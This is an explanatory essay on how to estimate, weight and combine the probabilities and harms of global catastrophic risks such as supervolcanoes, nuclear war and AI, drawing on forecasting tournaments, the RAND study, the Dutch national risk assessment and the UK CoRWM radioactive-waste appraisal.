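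| Supervolcano | 0.0067% a year | a supereruption, whatever it does to people |
| Climate change | under 1% | warming of more than 4°C |
| Nuclear war | "negligible" to over 80% this century | the spread of other people's estimates |
| Pandemic | no figure | factors that raise or lower the risk |
| AI | "deeply uncertain" | a catastrophe that AI makes possible |

Converted to the study's 30-year horizon, the probabilities are about 0.0003% for the asteroid and 0.2% for the supereruption. The supereruption is therefore about 670 times as likely, but that doesn't make it 670 times as large a risk, because the asteroid entry already includes worldwide devastation and the supereruption entry doesn't. Comparing the two risks would require knowing how often a supereruption leads to worldwide collapse, which can't be estimated from the geological record.

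Even for a well-documented hazard, the most important part of the estimate may depend on judgement. Suppose geologists had used an excellent record to establish that R has a 0.8% chance of occurring. The one-in-ten chance that R then kills everyone would still be a judgement, and that outcome accounts for about 95% of R's expected deaths. A reader who sees only the 0.8% could easily think the whole row is equally well supported.

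### Sixty-seven published estimates

Beard and colleagues collected 67 published probability estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. They identified ten methods and rated each on four criteria. These are their ratings for seven of the methods:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | very low | very low | high | very low |
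| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Adapted scientific models | high | high | very low | high |
| Networks of linked probabilities | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Averages of many opinions | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured expert discussion | medium to high | medium | low | medium |

Beard and colleagues found no best method, and they didn't claim that the four criteria matter equally. The philosophical arguments include the doomsday argument, which starts from the assumption that people alive now are unlikely to be among the very first humans who will ever live. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. Beard and colleagues think such arguments may still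 help people choose a starting estimate before looking at the evidence.

Beard and colleagues complain most sharply that researchers keep repeating poor estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited rate for supereruptions is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. One researcher who estimated the risk of nuclear war openly selected evidence so as not to seem "alarmist". Many researchers could have stated their uncertainty with little extra work but didn't, mainly because a confident number looks more credible. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods such as Delphi, which the 2026 survey of 24 AI risks has since applied.

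Seth Baum, who co-wrote the cost-effectiveness paper with Barrett, replied to the review in 2020 in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum accepted most of the review but pointed out that easier methods tend to give worse results, as the ratings above also show. Better estimates therefore take more work, and Baum argued that they are only sometimes worth it because many decisions don't depend on the exact probability. Baum also wanted analysts to pay more attention to how severe an event must be before humanity fails to recover, and to catastrophes that happen together.

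### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest forecasting tournament on these questions ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to reward its accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

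The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers for all causes combined. The tournament also asked about AI alone, and the specialists in the last row are the AI experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

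Individual estimates differed much more than the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for AI extinction was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. The superforecasters' ranking of hazards also depended on the outcome. They thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2.13%), but AI was more likely to kill everyone (0.38% against 0.074%).

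Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people seek confirmation of their existing beliefs when no result is due soon that could embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that a general outlook influenced all three estimates.

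Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has taken extinction risk seriously for years. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was roughly a million times lower. Wording probably affects specialists less, but nobody has shown by how much.

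Some of the short-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
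| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results don't show that the specialists were also right about extinction. They are related, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate, partly because both expected too much of climate technology. People's short-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it doesn't show whose extinction estimate to trust.

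The tournament's AI figures are now mostly of historical interest because participants last updated them a month before ChatGPT's release. A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked experts in May and June 2026 for the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are forecasts of catastrophe, so they aren't comparable with the extinction row above.

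Estimates also vary with who answers. In February 2026, 59 people invited to the Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Most of them had chosen to work on these dangers because they consider them likely. The estimate also includes disempowerment in which nobody dies.

### RAND's case against centring on probabilities

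The RAND study covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each hazard, Willis and colleagues describe how a catastrophe could unfold, what it could do to people, ecosystems and societies, how good the evidence is, and what might reduce the danger. They don't score the hazards or rank them overall.

They give two reasons for not centring the study on probabilities. First, the evidence is sparse, because AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists understand abrupt climate change poorly. They think asking experts in a structured way wouldn't fix this, and they expect to have low confidence in estimates from any source for the foreseeable future. Second, the six hazards arise from very different processes, so comparing them mainly by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal".

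Describing each chain of events separates the steps that scientists understand from those they don't, and shows where someone could intervene. In the study's example of solar storms, a government could shield equipment, shut down the grid when warned of a storm, stockpile transformers or store food. An official can see why each measure would help without knowing how likely a storm is.

An official who can't afford to address every hazard implicitly ranks them when dividing the budget. Beard and colleagues argue that people have to set priorities among risks and judge actions that reduce one risk while raising another, and that both tasks require quantification.

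Suppose a government can pay for a project to reduce either risk R or risk S. The project for R averts 676,000 expected deaths. S would kill 5 billion people on average, and the project for S removes 20% of that risk, so it averts 1 billion deaths multiplied by the chance of S. The two projects avert the same number of expected deaths when that chance is 0.0676%. If an official wants to avert as many expected deaths as possible but declines to estimate the chance of S and funds the project for R, they are acting as if the chance were lower than 0.0676%. The official may have other aims, such as fairness between regions, so a budget is better evidence of priorities than of beliefs about probability.

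The calculation also supports Baum's point, because if all plausible estimates for S lie above 0.07%, S's project is better whatever the exact figure. RAND's approach seems right for working out *how* to reduce a hazard, but choosing between hazards requires at least a rough range of probabilities.

### Evidence quality belongs in the range

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, ask how researchers should compare risks that have different amounts of evidence behind them. A common answer, scoring evidence quality in its own column like the other criteria, skews the comparison. Adding points for weak evidence makes a hazard look worse merely because nobody has studied it, while subtracting points favours the hazards with the longest research literature.

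The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate terms for how likely an outcome is and how confident its authors are in the finding. Willis and colleagues similarly use low confidence to mean that new research could easily change a finding, not that the outcome is improbable. In a numerical table, weak evidence should therefore widen the probability range.

Suppose nobody knew S's exact chance, and the evidence allowed anything from 0.01% to 1%. S's expected deaths would then lie between 500,000 and 50 million, so S could be the smallest of the four hazards or by far the largest. S overtakes Q at a chance of 0.2%, so research that could tell whether the true figure is above or below that might be very valuable. A score of "2 out of 5 for evidence" wouldn't show how useful that research could be.

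A wider range can also change the best single estimate. The logarithmic midpoint of S's range is 0.1%, the same as its original chance. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.215%, because the range extends much further above 0.1% than below it. This gives S about 10.7 million expected deaths and moves it from third place to first. An analyst who already regarded 0.1% as the average should widen the range without raising the average, so the central figure in a table needs to be labelled as either the midpoint or the average.

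### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small estimates have a further weakness. An argument may conclude that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, but there is also some chance that the argument contains a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth as their main case. The full probability has two parts:

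P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the argument's own figure. Lowering that figure further would hardly change the total.

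Such mistakes happen even in careful work. In one of their examples, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb yielded about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

The size of this floor depends on the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Finding an error in a proof that a machine is safe doesn't make the machine dangerous, so that chance may be tiny as well. A second argument for the same conclusion also lowers the floor, but only to the extent that the two wouldn't fail for the same reason. Whether to act on the tiny probabilities that remain is a separate question about the decision rule.

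### Averaging experts who disagree

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If a table has only one cell for this risk, the two estimates have to be combined, and the result depends heavily on the type of average.

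The arithmetic mean adds the two estimates and divides by two. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the square root. The second column of results shows what would happen if the sceptics had said one in a billion:

| Type of average | 20% and 0.12% | 20% and one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.06% | 10.00% |
| Geometric mean | 1.55% | 0.0014% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.70% | 0.0016% |

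The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate, so making the low estimates even lower barely changes it. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates, and a single answer of zero, which several participants in the 2022 tournament gave, makes it zero. The geometric means of the catastrophe and no-catastrophe probabilities here also add up to only about 91%, instead of 100%. Averaging the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) avoids this last problem.

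The arithmetic mean is right if a reader thinks each group has a 50% chance of having the correct probability, because the overall chance is then half of 20% plus half of 0.12%. The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are estimating the same quantity and tend to be too high or too low by some factor.

The odds version also handles new evidence more consistently. If both groups see evidence that multiplies their odds by ten, the averaged odds also rise tenfold, whether the groups average before or after updating. With the arithmetic mean, they get about 36% if they update first and about 53% if they average first.

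If two experts estimate the probability of S at 0.01% and 1%, the geometric mean is 0.1%, so S has 5 million expected deaths and ranks third. The arithmetic mean is 0.505%, which gives 25 million expected deaths and puts S first by a wide margin. Readers can't see how much the rank depends on the choice of mean if a table reports only the average, so the table should show the individual estimates too.

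Many surveys use the median, which ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. However, when an estimate has several steps, the product of the median answers can differ from the median of the experts' overall estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying the two medians gives 10%, but the experts' overall estimates are 0.9%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 5%.

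## Setting the weights

Once every risk has a score on every criterion, the makers of a table have to decide how much each criterion counts. Many skip this step and add the scores, but this also sets weights, because a point on one criterion then makes up for a point on any other.

Suppose a table compares the four invented hazards on two criteria, expected deaths and the probability of extinction. Expected deaths already include the deaths of everyone alive at the time of an extinction, so the second criterion stands only for the extinction loss, F, which is the loss beyond those deaths, expressed in lives.

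| Hazard | Expected deaths | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 million | 0 |
| Q | 10 million | 0 |
| R | 6.76 million | 0.08% |
| S | 5 million | 0.05% |

Adding deaths in millions to extinction probability in percent gives 10 for Q, 6.84 for R, 5.05 for S and 1 for P. One percentage point of extinction probability then counts as much as 1 million deaths, which values F at 100 million lives. Someone with the same view of extinction could instead write the probability as chances in a million, which turns R's 0.08% into 800. The totals are then about 807 for R, 505 for S, 10 for Q and 1 for P, and F is worth 1 trillion lives.

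### What a weight measures

Analysts get rid of the units by rescaling each criterion before they add. The usual formula is the additive value function:

*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*)

Here *v*ᵢ(*a*) is hazard *a*'s score on criterion *i*, rescaled so that the mildest level in the table is 0 and the worst is 1. The weight on that criterion is *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. A higher total means a worse hazard. The formula makes sense only if the criteria are preferentially independent.

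A hazard that moves from the mildest to the worst level on one criterion gains exactly that criterion's weight. The weight is therefore the worth of the whole move, and it means nothing until someone says how large the move is. In this table, the move is 9 million expected deaths on the first criterion and 0.08% of F on the second, so:

F = 11.25 billion × (weight on extinction ÷ weight on expected deaths)

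Equal weights imply that F is 11.25 billion lives, somewhat more than the present population. Someone who chooses equal weights to avoid taking a position on how large F should be has still chosen this figure.

The same weight can also imply a different F in a different table. Suppose the extinction criterion has 40% of the weight, which implies an F of 7.5 billion and gives Q a total of 0.60 and S a total of 0.52. If R drops out of the table, S has the highest extinction probability, 0.05%, so it scores 1 on that criterion. Its total rises to 0.67, which puts it ahead of Q, and the 40% weight now implies an F of 12 billion.

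*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the correction for scores that rise in a straight line. The analyst multiplies the old weight by the new range, divides by the old range, and then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In the example, 40% × 0.05 ÷ 0.08 is 25%, which becomes about 29% after rescaling. F is 7.5 billion again, and Q is back above S.

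### Asking how important a criterion is

People who set weights often ask how important each criterion is. Most would probably answer that extinction is more important than expected deaths. They might say so whether the highest extinction probability in the table was 8% or one in a trillion, but those two tables need very different weights.

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) discusses 12 mistakes people make when they compare objectives. Keeney defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. Asking how important an objective is can't produce a trade-off, because the question doesn't include any amounts.

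*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. This was true of both methods the study used to measure weights, though regression did better than direct ratio. In the direct ratio method, people state how many times as important one criterion is as another. In the regression method, researchers infer the weights statistically from people's judgements. Von Nitzsch and Weber also measured the adjustment on an index where 0 means that people ignored the range and 1 means that they adjusted fully. According to Monat, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with an average of 0.34.

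The wording of the question makes a large difference to how well weights follow the range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments. By Monat's account, the index was only 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, where the question states the range, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs. Fischer argues that people notice the range more when a task makes them compare a difference on one criterion with a difference on another. In *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, which compared four methods, swing weights and trade-offs also followed the range better than direct ratios or the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare criteria in pairs.

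An index of 0.62 can still be too low to change which option wins. In Monat's example, a buyer compares cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100 and gives price 70% of the weight. The cheapest car wins, although it is no better than the others on fuel economy, performance or style. If the buyer had prices from $12,000 to $20,000 in mind when setting the weights, correcting all the weights for the actual range of each criterion would cut the weight on price to about 18%, and the most expensive car would win. With an index of 0.62, the weight on price would be 51% and the cheapest car would still narrowly win.

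People may have a sensible reason for not adjusting their weights to the range. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the options change slightly. Six later experiments by Beattie and Baron fit this explanation. In five of them, the weights did not change with the range. The exception was an experiment with made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, for which nobody could have had a familiar range.

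Monat would therefore let people name their own range, such as a terrible price and an excellent one, and use importance weights with that range. In a test with 42 people, both this method and swing weighting nearly always picked the car Monat considered best. But with swing weighting, six people preferred the cheapest car to the middle one, which Monat counts as a mistake. The middle car cost $100 more for one extra mile per gallon and one extra point for style, so preferring the cheaper one seems defensible. Monat's method also suits cars much better than catastrophes, because few people know what an excellent or terrible probability of extinction would be.

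### Swing weighting on the four hazards

Swing weighting puts the range into the question. With the two criteria in the table, an analyst and an official could go through these steps:

1. The analyst notes the mildest and worst levels in the table, which are 1 million and 10 million expected deaths, and extinction probabilities of 0 and 0.08%.
2. The analyst describes an imaginary hazard with the worst level of both and asks which criterion the official would rather move to its mildest level. The official chooses expected deaths, and that swing gets 100 points.
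3. The analyst asks how much the other swing is worth by comparison. The official says 50 points.
4. The analyst divides each number by the total of 150, which gives weights of 67% and 33%.
5. The analyst works out what the answer implies. If 0.08% of F is worth half of 9 million lives, F is about 5.6 billion. An official who finds that figure absurd goes back to step 3.

With these weights, R has a total of 0.76, Q has 0.67, S has 0.50 and P has 0. The order for other weights is:

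| Weight on extinction | Implied F | Order, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Q, R, S, P |
| about 26% | 4.05 billion | Q and R tie, then S, P |
| 33% | 5.6 billion | R, Q, S, P |
| about 47% | 10 billion | R, then Q and S tie, then P |
| 50% | 11.25 billion | R, S, Q, P |
| 99% | 1.1 trillion | R, S, Q, P |

R ranks above Q once the extinction criterion has more than about 26% of the weight. R is worse than S on both criteria, so it ranks above S whatever the weights, and P always ranks last. To rank the hazards, the official therefore only needs to decide whether F is below 4.05 billion, between 4.05 and 10 billion, or above 10 billion.

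The question in step 2 can mislead, however, because expected deaths and extinction probability overlap. A hazard with a 0.08% chance of killing all 8 billion people has at least 6.4 million expected deaths, so nobody could reduce its expected deaths to 1 million without also reducing the extinction probability. An official who imagines preventing extinction will naturally think of those 8 billion deaths, which the first criterion already counts.

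An official might think that extinction is bad only because of those 8 billion deaths. F should then be zero, and Q should rank first. But the official may reason that the extinction swing saves 6.4 million expected lives, compared with 9 million for the other swing, and so give the extinction swing 71 points. That is 42% of the weight, which is enough to put R first. To avoid this, the analyst could ask instead about a 0.08% chance that everyone now alive lives out a normal life but no more children are ever born. This isolates F fairly well, though the last generation's old age might be grim.

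Swing weighting also has biases. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) describes earlier research in which it gave minor criteria too much weight and major ones too little. Suppose an official thinks the extinction swing matters 100 times as much as the deaths swing, but gives the deaths swing 10 points out of 100 because 1 point looks callous. The implied F falls from about 1.1 trillion lives to 112.5 billion. The four hazards keep the same ranking, but the official would pay only about a tenth as much for a small reduction in the probability of extinction.

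The main alternative is to ask for a trade-off directly, for example how many expected deaths would be as bad as a 0.08% chance of losing F. When Sun and colleagues tested this approach with 336 people choosing between apartments, the weights depended on which criterion the questions used as the reference for the others. Using both the most and the least important criterion as references reduced this bias. With two criteria, an analyst can do something similar by asking the question in both directions and checking whether the answers agree.

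### Equal weights

The best-known case for using equal weights comes from research on prediction. In a 1979 paper, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a simple sum of standardised scores often predicts results better than experts do. (A standardised score measures how far something is from the average, in units of the typical spread.) In data on graduate admissions, equal weights beat the admissions committee's judgement and could also beat weights that a regression had estimated from a small sample. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had given a mathematical explanation in 1975. Estimated weights partly fit the noise in the data, and equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated.

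Equal weights also prevent people from adjusting the weights to make a favourite risk come out on top, but someone can still give a favourite concern more total weight by splitting it into several criteria.

The argument holds only if people know which direction is worse on each criterion, the scales have comparable spreads, and the right weights aren't too unequal. Positive correlation between the criteria also helps a great deal. Suppose two standardised criteria have a correlation of 0.5 and the right weights are 3 to 1. The equally weighted total then has a correlation of 0.96 with the correctly weighted one, so using it does little harm. If the criteria instead have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two totals falls to 0.76.

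These conditions are reasonable for a county that compares floods and storms by deaths, injuries and damaged houses, but they fail for a criterion that spans many orders of magnitude. On a linear scale from 0 to 8 billion deaths, 5 million deaths score 0.0006 and 500 million score 0.0625. This hundredfold difference takes up about 6% of the scale, so a modest difference on any other criterion with the same weight outweighs it. A logarithmic scale spreads the hazards out, but if the analyst adds the logarithm to other scores, an increase from 50 deaths to 500 counts as much as one from 50 million to 500 million.

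The right weights may also be far from equal. If F is zero, the extinction criterion should have no weight, and if F is 1 trillion lives, it should have about 99%. People who disagree about F often disagree by factors of thousands, so being in the middle is not a good reason to choose 50%. Dawes could also check the weights against how the students later performed, but no later event can reveal the correct value of F, because F partly expresses how much people care about future generations.

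### Several sets of weights in the Netherlands

People who can't agree on one set of weights can calculate the ranking with several. The Dutch government did this in the national risk assessment that followed its 2007 security strategy. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Pruyt and Wijnmalen, 2010) describes how the assessment applied multi-criteria methods with a "pluralistic" approach to weighting, and then tested how robust the results were. Even when everyone accepts the weights, a ranking may depend on the aggregation rule, and using more than one method guards against this.

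The invented hazards illustrate such a test with three sets of weights. If the extinction criterion has 10% of the weight, the order is Q, R, S, P. With 40% it is R, Q, S, P, and with 80% it is R, S, Q, P. Four of the six pairs keep the same order throughout. Only Q's position relative to R and S changes, so people who disagree about the weights don't need to argue about P, which is last each time.

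The test's result depends on which sets of weights the analysts include. If the highest weight they tried on extinction were 20%, Q would come first every time and look like a robust winner. Analysts can also easily fill the list with similar sets, so the share of sets in which a hazard wins is weak evidence that its lead is robust.

In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, the psychologist Charles Vlek (2013) acknowledged that the Dutch assessment was thorough but criticised its "rigid multicriteria impact evaluation", its lack of stakeholder involvement and its forced comparison of very different scenarios. He also warned that an assessment run by experts could pre-empt decisions that belong to politicians, and recommended external review. Varying the weights addresses only part of this criticism. If experts choose the criteria, the scales and all the sets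 of weights, the range of results covers only the disagreements they thought of, and other people may object to a choice that was never varied.

### Radioactive waste and the first 300 years

The UK government set up the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) in 2003 to recommend what to do with waste that can remain dangerous for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The main choice was between burying it deep underground and keeping it in stores. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes an unusually careful use of swing weights. Specialists scored the options on 27 detailed criteria, grouped under 11 headings. The committee collected views on the criteria from citizens' panels, interest groups, schools and people living near nuclear sites, then set the weights itself, in public. For each detailed criterion, its members asked how large the difference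 was between the top and bottom of the scale and how much that difference mattered.

| Weight | Headings |
|---|---|
| 23.3% each | safety of the public during the first 300 years; security |
| 16.0% each | flexibility; burden on future generations |
| 7.7% | safety of workers |
| 7.1% | environment |
| 4.0% | ease of implementation |
| 1.7% | amenity, such as noise and traffic |
| 0.9% | social and economic effects |

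CoRWM warned that the low weight on amenity does not mean noise and traffic are unimportant. Noise and traffic depend heavily on the site, and the committee was comparing general methods before anyone had chosen a site.

Two of the 11 headings, cost and public safety after 300 years, are missing from the table. The committee handled cost separately because the estimates were very uncertain and the options differed less than expected. The period after 300 years covers nearly all of the time during which the waste is dangerous.

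The committee left it out because a repository is permanent, while a store works only as long as somebody guards and repairs it. CoRWM thought that UK regulators were unlikely to accept a safety case that relied on people doing this for more than 300 years, so it compared all the options over that period. It considered the long-term safety of burial separately, using specialist advice and discussions among its members. The heading for burdens on future generations covered some later effects, such as the cost and effort of looking after the waste, but not the danger of a leak in 10,000 years.

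Burial ranked above storage for high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, and this result was hard to overturn. Halving the weight on future burdens didn't change it. The weight on flexibility would have had to rise from 16% to about 35% for storage to come first. The most severe test reflected the views of environmental groups. It raised the weight on the environment to 15.6% and the weight on amenity to 10.7%, and lowered burial's scores for future burdens. Burial without a long open phase still came first, but only just ahead of underground stores near the existing sites. The result for uranium was much less secure, because small changes in the weights on burden and flexibility would have favoured a central underground store.

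Most members of the committee were also confident that burial would be safe in the long term, so the weighted comparison and the separate judgement both favoured burial. If storage had scored better over 300 years but burial had looked safer over 100,000, the committee would have had to set the weight it had left out, the one for the later period. A government could likewise rank hazards by expected deaths and discuss extinction separately. That would work for R and S, since R is worse on both, but not for Q and R.

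Morton, who had been one of the consultants on the analysis, makes a further criticism with Dietz in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* (Dietz and Morton, 2011). They argue that CoRWM turned uncertainty into criteria such as "public safety" and "flexibility" and traded these off against the others, whereas a model with explicit probabilities would have made the main uncertainties easier to discuss. A low score for safety might mean a likely small leak or an unlikely large one, and no weight on safety can distinguish the two. Flexibility is valuable mainly because people may learn something that changes the best choice, so its value depends on how likely that is.

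CoRWM also had to find a solution the public would accept, after earlier attempts had failed. In *Nuclear risk management on stage*, Morton, Airoldi and Phillips, who all worked on the analysis, call the recommendations remarkably well received. Asking thousands of people about the criteria probably helped, even though the committee's members set the final weights.

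## Combining the scores into one ranking

People who agree on every score and weight can still get different rankings if they use different rules to combine the numbers. The choice of rule matters most for a hazard like R, whose typical outcome is far milder than its worst one.

### Multiplying by probability before adding

Likelihood fails the test for preferential independence, so it shouldn't be added to the harm scores. Suppose each hazard's score is the average of its chance of occurring and its mean death toll if it occurs, both on scales from 0 to 1, with 8 billion deaths as 1. A certain event that harms nobody then scores 0.5, and so does an impossible event that would kill everyone. P scores 0.10 and Q only 0.04, the lowest of the four hazards, although Q has the most expected deaths. Multiplying the two numbers avoids this problem, because a hazard with no chance of occurring or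 no harm then scores 0.

The multiplication has to be done separately for each outcome. With losses counted in lives, R's total is:

0.72% × 50 million + 0.08% × (8 billion + F) = 6.76 million + 0.08% × F

F, the extinction loss, applies only if nobody survives. Multiplying it by R's full 0.8% chance would give it ten times too much weight.

Adding across criteria is safe once each outcome's harms have been multiplied by its probability. The right-hand side of the equation is a column for expected deaths plus a column for the probability of extinction, with F as the exchange rate between them. Expected economic damage could be a third column. This works as long as the total harm from an outcome is the sum of its separate harms. If a power cut is much worse during a pandemic than at other times, the table's makers have to value the two together, as one outcome, before multiplying by its probability.

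### What each rule does with R

Expected deaths are 10 million for Q, 6.76 million for R, 5 million for S and 1 million for P. The probability of extinction is 0.08% for R, 0.05% for S, and zero for Q and P. The table below applies six rules to these figures. The rules that use weights give extinction 30% of the total weight, and the lexicographic rule ranks by extinction first.

| Rule | What the scores must provide | Can a mild score offset a severe one? | Order, worst first |
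|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | meaningful differences and an exchange rate between criteria | yes | R, Q, S, P |
| Product | a true zero on each criterion | yes, and a zero cancels everything | R, S, then P and Q tie |
| Worst score | one scale of badness for all criteria | no | Q and R tie, then S, P |
| Lexicographic | an order on each criterion | no | R, S, Q, P |
| ELECTRE with a veto | an order, and differences for the veto | up to a limit | Q and R unranked, then S, P |
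| PROMETHEE | an order, or differences in some versions | partly | R, Q, S, P |

In a weighted sum, enough expected deaths can outweigh any probability of extinction, so R's rank depends on the weights. Adding more criteria makes it easier to miss a tail risk in the total. If ten criteria had equal weight, and R were average on nine and catastrophic on the tenth, the catastrophic score would have only 10% of the weight.

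Multiplying the criteria together requires no exchange rate between them. Counting deaths in thousands instead of millions makes every product 1,000 times larger and doesn't change the order. But Q can't cause extinction, so its product is zero and it ties with P. Its product would still be zero if it killed 7 billion people. Multiplication makes sense for probability and harm because neither matters without the other, but it makes no sense for deaths and extinction, since deaths are bad whether or not humanity dies out.

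Ranking each hazard by its worst score keeps a hazard with a small chance of extreme harm from being ranked too low, provided that this chance is scored as a separate criterion. The UK register may do something like this, since the most severe consequences drive its overall impact score. The rule needs a common scale for all the criteria, and Q and R tie only because the table treats the worst level of each criterion as equally bad. The rule also ignores every score except the worst, so R would still tie with Q if R's expected deaths were 9 million.

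A lexicographic rule ranks hazards by the probability of extinction and uses expected deaths only to break ties. An otherwise harmless hazard with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone would rank above Q, even though it has 0.008 expected deaths and Q has 10 million. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, considers a similar rule for scientific theories, which ranks them by fit to the data and uses simplicity to break ties. He finds it unattractive because data are noisy, so a slightly better fit may mean nothing. Estimates of extinction probability are far noisier than most scientific data, so errors in them could easily determine the whole ranking.

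ELECTRE and PROMETHEE are families of outranking methods, which compare options in pairs. In ELECTRE, one hazard counts as at least as bad as another if the criteria that support this claim have enough weight and no criterion counts too strongly against it. Suppose a claim needs 65% of the weight and is vetoed if the other hazard's extinction probability is more than 0.06 percentage points higher. The claim that Q is at least as bad as R has the support of expected deaths, with 70% of the weight, but it is vetoed because R's extinction probability is 0.08 points higher. The claim that R is at least as bad as Q fails because it has only 30% of the weight.

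The veto stops Q's larger number of expected deaths from hiding R's tail, but it leaves the two unranked rather than putting R first. That may be appropriate when nobody can say which is worse, and in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Aires and Ferreira (2018) consider such methods relevant when decision-makers can't fully state their preferences. But a government with money to address only one hazard still has to choose. The veto limit of 0.06 points is also hard to justify, and raising it to 0.09 would remove the veto and rank Q first.

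PROMETHEE compares hazards in pairs, turns their difference on each criterion into a preference from 0 to 1, and combines these preferences using the criteria's weights. A hazard's score is its average preference over the other hazards minus their average preference over it. In the simplest version, any difference counts as a preference of 1, so R's 0.08% chance of extinction gives it the same advantage over Q as a one-in-a-trillion chance would. Some other versions give larger differences a higher preference up to a cap, beyond which a worse tail doesn't change the score.

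### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A simpler idea is to let the criteria vote. Suppose a table ranks three of the hazards by expected deaths, by probability of extinction, and by deaths in the milder outcome (or the only one, for Q):

| Criterion | Worst | Middle | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | Q | R | S |
| Probability of extinction | R | S | Q |
| Deaths in the milder outcome | S | Q | R |

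Two of the three criteria rank Q above R, two rank R above S, and two rank S above Q. These majorities form a cycle, so no hazard ranks as the worst. Deaths in the milder outcome overlap with expected deaths, so a careful table wouldn't use both, but criteria that don't overlap can produce the same pattern. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for voters in 1785.

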